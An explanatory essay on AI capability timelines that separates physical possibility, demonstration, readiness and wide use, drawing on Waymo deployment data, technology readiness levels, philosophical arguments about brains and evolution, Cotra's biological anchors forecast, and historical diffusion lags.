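# Physical possibility versus deployment readiness in arguments about AI capability timelines

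## What "possible", "demonstrated", "ready" and "in wide use" each claim

The sentence "AI can drive a car" has at least four meanings. It can mean that driving by machine is physically possible (no law of nature prevents it), demonstrated (a machine has done it), ready for deployment (a machine does it well enough for people to rely on it), or in wide use (machines now do a good part of the driving). The distinction matters for capability timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Two forecasters who give dates twenty years apart for "AI that can drive" may not disagree, because one may be predicting the first unaided trip and the other the year when most taxis have no driver.

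Physical possibility is the weakest claim. It holds if no law of nature rules the system out, and it implies nothing about cost, method or date. A physicist could establish it by showing that the task stays within known limits on speed, energy and information, but people more often point to something that already does the task. Humans drive with two eyes and a brain, so some arrangement of matter can drive, though this leaves open how far the same applies to computers.

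A capability counts as demonstrated once the system has done the task under known conditions. One good record is enough if it includes the conditions and any help people gave. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. Most of those miles had a trained operator in the driver's seat, so they don't establish whether the cars could have driven alone. The project demonstrated driverless travel in 2015, when one of its cars first made a trip on public roads with no human driver available to take over.

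To call a system ready for deployment is to claim that it does the task often enough, safely enough and cheaply enough for people to rely on it under ordinary conditions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They write that people often measure capability as success under given conditions, but that in many contexts what matters most is "the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials". The evidence for that is a long operating record and something to compare it with. In September 2026 Waymo published such a record, covering 270 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it is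 the kind of evidence a claim of readiness needs, and a single drive can't provide it.

A technology is in wide use when it does a substantial share of a task across an economy. Economists call the process of getting there diffusion. Measuring that share requires a total, which reports of growth tend to omit. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record for the state, and 33.3 million miles over the quarter. Californians drive roughly 300 billion miles a year, so Waymo's share of the state's driving was less than 0.05%. At the end of 2026, then, "AI can drive a car" is true if "can" means possible or demonstrated, true in certain cities if it means ready, and false if it means in wide use.

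A system that is ready has also been demonstrated, since a car that drives reliably has driven at least once. Anything that has been demonstrated is possible, but a possible system may never have been demonstrated, and a demonstrated one may not be ready. Wide use does not prove that a system is ready, because people sometimes adopt systems that do not work well.

### Ready where, how reliably, at what cost and with whose help

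A claim that a system is ready is incomplete unless it specifies the terms, most obviously the operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks in which the system has to work. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Commission, gives the example of a lane-keeping system that needs no human backup on a well-lit highway. The same system may need a driver on call at night and constant supervision in rain, fog or snow.

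Waymo's engineers judge readiness one domain at a time. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives residential streets with a 25-mile-an-hour limit as an example of a domain the company would assess, and adds that the performance criteria "necessarily vary" with the domain, the use and the vehicle. In the summer of 2026, for example, the company halted freeway driving for more than two months while its cars kept serving city streets. Soon afterwards it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the service to 14 cities, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

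The failure rate that users will tolerate depends on how serious a failure is for them. Engineers count reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Software that reads printed text gets about 98% or 99% right, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues judge good enough for most applications. Waymo was giving about 51,000 rides a day in California in September. If it also failed 1% or 2% of the time, it would fail on about 500 to 1,000 rides a day.

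Cost is easy to overlook because demonstrations rarely report it. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Those miles wear out cars and use electricity without earning a fare. A fleet could be very safe and still be too expensive to replace ordinary taxis.

The human assistance rate is how often people step in, on site or remotely, to keep an apparently autonomous system working. In the same quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about 4 times per 100 rides. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that whether robotaxis make money will depend on this kind of number. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power failure across much of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they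 sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and stationary cars blocked intersections. The staff could keep up only with the normal load, and passengers on a normal day would have had no reason to know that the staff were there.

Change any one of these terms and the verdict on readiness can change, even if the car stays the same.

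### Technology readiness levels

Engineers were using a scale of technological maturity, called technology readiness levels, long before the arguments about AI timelines. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974, with seven levels, and the agency moved to nine in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. *Technology Readiness Levels*, a NASA white paper (Mankins, 1995), describes the scale as a way to assess how mature a technology is and to compare the maturity of different technologies. Government agencies commonly use it, according to *Appendix VIII* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The version below follows Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who adapted the scale to AI.

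| Level | What the developers have done | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | Laboratory |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application | Laboratory |
| 3 | Proved the concept by experiment | Laboratory |
| 4 | Made the components work together | Laboratory |
| 5 | Validated the technology in near-real conditions | Simulation or similar |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in near-real conditions | Simulation or similar |
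| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in real operation | Real environment |
| 8 | Completed the system and qualified it for use | Real environment |
| 9 | Proved the system in real operation | Real environment |

Levels 3 to 7 are roughly grades of demonstration, each under more realistic conditions than the one before, and levels 8 and 9 come close to readiness. The scale doesn't measure how widely a technology is used. NASA gives the space shuttle's fuel cells as an example of level 9, though only five shuttles ever flew in space.

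The scale fits AI less well than it fits fuel cells because, according to Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) in *RAIL*, AI systems depend on data, behave partly at random and can get worse when the conditions of use differ from those of training. A laboratory result is therefore weaker evidence of performance in the field for an AI system than for a valve or a battery. Several groups have tried to revise the scale. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, rate a whole system at the level of its least mature part, so an excellent model inside an unfinished product counts as unfinished. They also include monitoring after launch in the process, and they note that projects often stall at the handoff from research team to product team, which some call "the valley of death".

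The harder problem is that a technology's level depends on how general a task it is meant to do. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put software that reads printed documents at level 9, software for free-form handwriting at levels 5 to 9, and software for badly damaged ancient texts at levels 2 to 6, so "computers can read" had no single level. Similarly, they put cars that drive themselves within set limits at levels 5 to 7 and cars that drive themselves anywhere far lower. Vasquez and colleagues make it a rule to rate each system against the scope its makers claim for it. Under that rule, "this car can drive in Phoenix" gets a higher level than "this car can drive" on the same evidence.

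A product can also rate high on NASA's scale and very low on a stricter one. Browne and colleagues, whose work Vasquez and colleagues review, designed a scale for national security that adds minimum standards for areas such as governance, data and the people who will operate the system. Some commercially mature products at level 9 on NASA's scale rated level 1 on theirs.

The main limitation of readiness levels for predicting dates, though, is that they record a technology's current stage but not its rate of progress. Of two technologies at level 6, one may be a year from level 9 and the other thirty years. Mankins (1998) recognised this in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty* and proposed a second measure for how hard the remaining development would be. The levels also don't specify a failure rate, so a system with one remote helper per thousand machines would be rated the same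 as a system with one per machine. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explicitly leave out the financial cost of deployment, regulatory delay and social acceptance, which account for much of the gap between a qualified product and a common one.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to infer that a technology will soon be used because it is possible or has been demonstrated. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within about five years. His reason was a forecast of capability, but the advice also depended on hospitals buying the systems, regulators and insurers accepting them, and image reading being most of what radiologists did. Nine years later the jobs showed no sign of going away. One can accept much of Hinton's forecast about image reading and still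 reject his advice.

The opposite error is to conclude that a capability is impossible or far off because it is not in use. In 2025, some sceptics of near-term human-level AI argued that paid work is the best test of what a system can do. Since language models were not replacing many workers or clearly making them more productive, these sceptics inferred that the models could do almost nothing and that human-level AI within seven years was next to impossible.

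Firms have good reason to adopt tools that work, so their not adopting one is some evidence against it. But it is weak evidence about what the technology can do, because high prices, legal risk, slow management or 99.9% reliability where 99.99% is needed would also prevent adoption. It is even weaker evidence about what the technology will do in the future. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reasonably wrote that self-driving cars were taking off "very hesitantly and in very particular contexts". A reader who concluded that driverless cars were still far off would probably not have expected one state to have 1.5 million driverless rides a month four years later.

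A forecaster can make either error through the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. Chevron nozzles, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which a NASA manager called "almost meteoric". Seven years would be a failure for a phone app. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues think that research turns into products faster in AI than in non-digital sectors, which favours software as the comparison. The right comparison is much less clear for an AI system that has to pass clinical trials or move heavy objects near people.

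Brooks, who has scored his own dated predictions every year since 2018, distinguishes the speeds at which new research ideas appear, hype builds, technology is deployed at scale and fundamental changes spread through the economy. He writes that these are "very different" and that many people jump from one to another as though they were the same. He mostly has over-eager forecasts in mind, but sceptics can make the same mistake, because slow change in the economy is poor evidence of slow research.

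Deployment is not always the slow part. Brooks admits that he did not foresee how quickly flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would increase. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, so total flights grew by about 38% a year. The rocket is a complex machine, but it already worked when that period began.

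## What brains and evolution prove about artificial intelligence

The usual argument that human-level AI is physically possible is an existence proof, an argument that something can be built because an instance of it already exists. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2023) argues that machines that think like humans must be possible because humans are such machines. The argument has the following steps.

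1. Human brains think, in the sense that they do the things people call intelligent.
2. Brains are physical systems, and what they do follows from physical law.
3. So some physical systems can think.
4. People could build a physical system that does what a brain does.
5. A digital computer running software could be such a system.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute without claiming that something non-physical helps run the brain. Step 4 doesn't follow from them because it adds a human maker, and step 5 also adds a different material. If biologists grew a working brain in a vat, they would confirm step 4 but leave step 5 open. AI forecasts are nearly always about computers, so they depend on step 5, which needs its own support.

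### From brains to computers

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) offers that support in two arguments in *The Singularity*, where "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and an emulated brain would be AI. It follows that there will be AI before long unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it.

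Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, which is how every other organ in the body seems to work. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The second premise serves the same purpose as step 5. He supports it mainly by arguing that one can simulate microphysical processes, and therefore any machine made of them, as closely as one likes. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, and nobody expects to simulate a brain particle by particle in practice.

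Several well-known objections to AI challenge this premise. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that the brain could still be a mechanical system under either view, so engineers could build an artificial one that uses the same processes. This reply defends step 4, but if Penrose were right, it would not support step 5, because the resulting machine would not be an ordinary computer.

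John Searle and Ned Block object that a system could behave just like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. A capability forecast can do the same, since it is about what systems will do. Chalmers takes more seriously the view that non-physical processes affect the brain in ways nobody could emulate. He sees little evidence for this view but does not consider the question settled.

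Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976, pointing out that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it.

### Arguments that human-level AI is impossible

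A simple objection is that the existence of one thing does not prove that a different kind of thing is possible. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, is so sensitive to its starting position that no computer can predict the motion of a real one for long. According to the objection, if software cannot reproduce two swinging rods, the existence of brains is no reason to think that it can reproduce a brain.

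But a simulated double pendulum still swings like a real one, even though it soon falls out of step with the one on the table. AI needs only this looser likeness. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, credits a colleague, Stuart Shapiro, with observing that human-level intelligence covers a range and that an artificial system only has to get within it. It does not have to match any particular person thought for thought. The objection is still right that brains alone cannot establish step 5. The better evidence for that step now comes from computers, which already do many things that only brains could once do.

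The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, quoted in The Nation (2026), compares expecting AI to match human intelligence to expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs soon because they keep getting better at flying. This is a good warning against assuming that progress on some abilities will bring all the others. But hens show that laying eggs is physically possible, so the comparison isn't an argument that the other abilities are impossible.

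In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level intelligence is impossible to engineer. In Rapaport's reconstruction of their argument, the only way to engineer it is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. But the brain is a "complex system" in a technical sense, meaning that its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two and that averaging over space and time loses information about it. They argue that no model can predict such a system well enough for anyone to build the emulation.

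Rapaport mainly replies that Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows at most a practical impossibility with present techniques. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but they don't prove that there could be no other type. Rapaport also rejects the premise that AI needs an emulation of the brain. He argues that a system that gives suitable outputs for its inputs would be enough, even if its inner workings were nothing like a brain's.

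Rapaport also doubts that the model has to be exact. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't have that reliability, and Rapaport thinks what matters is whether the total number of serious accidents falls. Waymo applies that kind of test when it compares its crashes with those of human drivers. One can accept that a perfect model of the brain, or of traffic, is out of reach and still expect machines to drive.

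Iris van Rooij's group at Radboud University in the Netherlands makes a more formal argument. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they prove that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable. Roughly, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish the large cases.

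Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She must find a program, below some maximum length, that picks a fitting behaviour noticeably more often than chance. This seems a very low bar for "human-like", and her conditions are idealised, so they take the difficulty of her task as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

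They then connect the engineer's task to a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. The problem is to decide, from inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Anyone with a fast general method for the engineer's task could run it on the labelled inputs and see whether it learned anything. That would solve the hard problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

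The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof fails at this connection. The informal argument is about data on human behaviour, but the formal proof needs a method that can learn from any data that a computer could efficiently generate. That includes data that nothing could learn from, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be irreversible. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit, such as the rules that chess players' moves obey.

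He also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that neural networks have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, which neural networks learned to classify more than a decade ago. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

Intractability usually concerns the worst cases of a problem. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes similar results for mathematics itself. For example, finding proofs in the elementary theory of the real numbers is exponentially hard, even though a method exists that would always succeed eventually. Mathematicians still prove theorems about real numbers because not all the theorems they care about are worst cases.

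Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Nobody has shown that human behaviour has the kind of structure that makes it learnable. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in assumptions that make particular learning methods good at particular problems. He considers both to be serious barriers.

A more obvious reply to the Radboud group is that brains exist, so some process must have produced human-like cognition in a finite time. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that brains are evidence only that such cognition is possible. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but they object to treating that theoretical possibility as proof that people can feasibly build it. This answer is fair, but evolution is also a physical process subject to the limits on computation, so either the problem is easier than its worst case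 or evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

### How much evolution's success shows about difficulty

Luck is a serious possibility as an explanation for human intelligence, because people would see the same thing whether or not luck was needed. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares the hypothesis that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under both, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, in which observers' own existence filters what they can observe.

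The effect weakens Chalmers's step from "evolution did it" to "engineers can do it before long". If evolution needed 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets to produce intelligence once, its success on Earth would be no evidence that the problem is manageable. The effect does not weaken the case for physical possibility, since something that happens once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tries is still possible.

How much weaker the step becomes depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every such being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, however rare that was, so the finding does not favour either hypothesis.

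Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who at first thought the easy and hard hypotheses equally likely would then consider the easy one about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, they should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion about biology when it rests on so little biological evidence. Those people have to rely on the evolutionary record instead.

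Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait independently, is the most helpful part of the record, because the selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry but does not guarantee it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago respectively, also show impressive intelligence. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

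So the path from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is probably not extraordinarily hard. In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman describes the possibilities that remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence may be the hard part. Or the wormlike ancestor may happen to have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and all its descendants inherited that advantage. The absence of a second human-level species on Earth is weak evidence about which is right, because the first may well prevent others from evolving.

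Timing gives some further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which a person has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour. In the rare cases where the person succeeds, the hard locks all take about the same time, whether they would normally need ten hours or a million years. The time left at the end is also about as long as the typical gap between hard locks, so someone who knew only the leftover time could estimate how many hard locks there had been.

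On Earth, the "hour" is the period in which the planet can support life, and the locks are improbable steps in evolution. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through that period, with roughly a billion years remaining. The chance of completing n hard steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n, so among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears this early is about 0.8ⁿ. That share is 21% for seven hard steps, which is unremarkable, but about two in ten billion for a hundred. Under this model, at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

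There were thus probably few hard steps, but the model puts almost no limit on how hard each one was. The physicist Brandon Carter, who devised this kind of reasoning, inferred from the same dates that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If that time were much shorter, humans would probably have appeared earlier, so Carter concluded that it is much longer.

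Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a weaker form of the evolutionary argument holds. Under the self-sampling assumption, intelligence could still be exceptionally hard to evolve, but the evidence rules out many of the ways that could be true. This matters for AI if, as seems plausible, most of what engineers need to discover corresponds to what evolved after the first nervous systems.

### Adding a date

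None of these arguments produces a date. Chalmers uses "before long" in his conclusions, but he stipulates that it means "within centuries". A narrower forecast requires estimating what resources the task needs and when people will have them.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed for the most literal version of the evolutionary argument, in which engineers rerun evolution on a computer. They assume that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any time, and that a billion years of evolution must be simulated in one year. This would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, which would reach only the bottom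 of the range.

Engineers could certainly be more efficient than blind evolution, much of which went into things like immune systems rather than intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom say the efficiency gain might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. At the growth rate they use for computing, the difference between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude is about 130 years.

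The best-known forecast of AI timelines based on the brain is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", which the blogger Scott Alexander explains in his essay *Biological Anchors* as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then used that to estimate how much it would take to train a neural network of similar ability with 2020 methods. She did not trust any single estimate, so she took a weighted average of several. They ranged from the computation needed to train a network about as powerful as a brain to the computation needed to repeat everything done by the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors and their contemporaries.

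She then estimated how quickly "effective compute" would grow, meaning the amount of computation developers can afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the requirement, and her central estimate was the early 2050s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he did not believe the brain's computation was a useful guide to what AI would need. He expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant, as the aeroplane had done to earlier assumptions about flight. He also argued that the date was too late even under the report's own assumptions, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones.

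Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, revisited the dispute with five years of data. He thinks Cotra was right about a good deal, including the central role of computing power and how much companies would spend on it. Her largest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year. The research group Epoch AI later measured about 200%, meaning algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold the model implied.

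The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take roughly 22 years from 2020 to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, the date moved from 2043 to 2030 with no change in the estimates of what a brain does.

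Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers would have no benchmark for it to optimise directly. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other main component. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 classifier had become an easy one.

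In a comment that Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph raises a separate problem with the brain side of the calculation. Cotra judged that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys, and solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020, and Schneider-Joseph notes that they would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they would improve by more than nine orders of magnitude in twenty years.

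Alexander nevertheless sees the episode as fairly good news for this kind of forecasting, since correcting one or two inputs would have made the forecast look prescient. He also grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but thinks the reason was faster progress with existing methods, not the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Some of his readers disagree, and think the recent practice of letting models compute for longer before they answer is a new paradigm. The corrected date of 2030 remains unconfirmed, because it rests on the same uncertain target and assumes that growth continues. A model whose forecast moves by more than a decade when one input changes should also have wide error bars. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

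### Birds, engines and aeroplanes

The history of flight can help test this kind of reasoning because we know how it turned out. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines someone in the late 1800s who thinks engines are the main obstacle to building a flying machine. This person argues that once engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscles, people should be able to build one within a few years. A sceptic answers that nobody understands how birds flap, soar and steer, and that evolution took an immense number of generations to produce them.

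Kokotajlo's assistant collected figures on historical engines, and they support the optimist. Engines' power-to-weight ratios rose over the decades, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he saw the data. He infers that powered flight arrived in the decade it did because of progress in engines, and that the Wright brothers' insights and experiments determined who would fly first. The equivalent milestone for AI would be enough computing power to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

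The comparison is more persuasive as a reply to the common argument that AI must be far off because brains are complex, efficient and poorly understood. Evolution tends to produce complex and efficient designs even where cruder ones would work. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth harder, so natural selection favours efficiencies that an engineer with plenty of electricity can do without. Brains would therefore look just as mysterious even if a larger, simpler network could match them. Kokotajlo concludes that a sceptic who points to a special feature of the brain has to show both that AI needs it and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

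He thinks someone could make such a case about data. People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do, and jobs like running a company may not supply as many as a network needs. But he suspects a critic in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about energy efficiency or control in the air. Aeroplanes didn't need a bird's efficiency, and control was easier than it looked.

Kokotajlo calls the flight case "weak evidence" that AI will arrive at the brain-sized milestone, and he would like to see more cases of people trying to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. His caution seems right, because flight is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. Cotra's examples of kidneys and leaves suggest that engineers can do either better or worse than biology. It is also much clearer that an aeroplane needs a light, powerful engine than that AI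 needs a network of a particular size. Even a perfect parallel would date only AI's equivalent of the first flight, not its safe and widespread use.

### What the existence of brains leaves open

The existence of brains proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible and, with a modest assumption about simulation, makes it likely that computers can have it too. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes, but neither the existence of brains nor his arguments establish which will work. A brain's low energy use also doesn't indicate what resources it would take to find a design that works as well.

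Brains and evolution also leave open how reliable an AI system will be. Human drivers show that a physical system can go a long way between crashes, but not that a particular combination of cameras and software will, or that the first machine able to drive at all will be nearly as dependable.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based this on the slow history of AI software. The two arguments, from brains and from evolution, would have been equally sound if he had said 2030 or 2200. Moravec used the existence proof in 1976, and it was as good then as it is today, so it cannot favour one decade over another.

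## How long earlier technologies took to go from first success to wide use

To estimate a date, forecasters often look at how long earlier technologies took to come into use. The table gives approximate years for six of them. The years in the "dependable" column are the most debatable because no single event makes a machine reliable.

| Technology | Known to be possible | First shown | Dependable | Common |
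|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Antiquity (birds) | 1903 | 1930s | 1950s |
| Fission power in France | 1939 | 1942 (in the US) | 1959 | 1980 |
| Fusion power | 1930s (the Sun) | 2022, in part | Not yet | Not yet |
| Quantum factoring of large numbers | 1994 (on paper) | 2001, for the number 15 | Not yet | Not yet |
| V-2 rocket | 1920s | 1942 | Never fully | 1944 |
| Falcon 9 rocket | 1957 (earlier orbital rockets) | 2010 | By 2018 | 2020s |

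Powered flight took about half a century to go from first success to common use. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds. Airlines had a dependable passenger aircraft by 1936, when the Douglas DC-3 entered service. By the late 1950s, more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea.

Nuclear fission developed faster at first. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor four years later. Commercial nuclear power took longer. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, date the first commercial nuclear electricity in France to 1959 and wide use there to 1980.

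Fusion was just as clearly possible, because by the end of the 1930s physicists had worked out how it powers the Sun. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory in California, got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, and at the end of 2026 fusion is still not a power source. Someone in 1945 who knew only that fission and fusion were physically possible could not have guessed that fission would supply commercial electricity within about 15 years and that fusion would not do so within 80.

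The case for quantum factoring began with mathematics rather than an example in nature. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method for quickly finding the prime factors of large numbers on a quantum computer, which would break much of the encryption used on the internet. According to Brooks, a group at IBM factored 15, a four-bit number, in 2001, and by late 2024 the record was 35 bits. The encryption keys have at least 1,024 bits. The record has risen by about 1.3 bits a year, and at that pace it would take several more centuries to reach that length.

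That calculation is a poor forecast because better error correction could raise the record suddenly. Shor's method assumes a machine that makes no errors, but real quantum computers accumulate them. In January 2026, Brooks doubted that a new correction method would emerge, pass its tests and reach production at scale within ten years. He also pointed out that a conventional supercomputer simulating a quantum one had factored a 39-bit number, larger than any that a real quantum computer had factored.

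### Two rockets that spread quickly

Germany developed the V-2, the first ballistic missile used in war, in the early 1940s. According to Brooks, engineers launched more than a thousand in tests before the army first fired one at a target in September 1944. In the remaining eight months of the war, the army fired 3,172 armed V-2s, about 13 a day.

The V-2 went into wide use quickly partly because it did not have to meet the requirements of a civilian product. Many of the rockets broke up in flight or missed by miles, which the German army could accept in a weapon aimed at cities. The army also did not need to find customers or make a profit, and it used forced labour to build the rockets.

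SpaceX's Falcon 9 is a better guide to how quickly a technology can spread in peacetime. The rocket flew about six times a year in its first eight years and 67 times a year in the next eight, raising its total from 46 flights to 582, the growth that surprised Brooks. This was easier because orbital rockets had existed since 1957, so SpaceX was improving an established technology. About half of the launches also carried the company's own cargo, mostly Starlink internet satellites, so it did not have to wait for outside demand to grow.

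Brooks had made no specific forecast for Falcon 9. His forecasts for its much larger successor, now called Starship, proved too optimistic, and the rocket had still not reached orbit by January 2026. A forecaster who used "SpaceX rockets" as a reference class would have been badly wrong about one of the two.

### Studies of many technologies

It is easy to pick individual cases that suit an argument, so several economists have measured lags across many technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to MRI scanners, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Its "adoption lag" is the time between a technology's invention and the year a country starts using it.

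They estimate that starting year from the shape of the country's growth curve. Use of a new technology tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so a curve that is still steep and bending suggests a recent start. For steam and motor ships, the method gives starting years of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lag was 25 years for the United States and 171 years for Nigeria.

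Comin and Hobijn obtained plausible and precise estimates for 836 of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology with enough data. The mean adoption lag was 47 years and the median was 35. In the version they published two years later (Comin and Hobijn 2010), the mean was 45. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. For each decade later that a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster on average. This trend was about as steep before 1950 as after, so it started long before digital technology.

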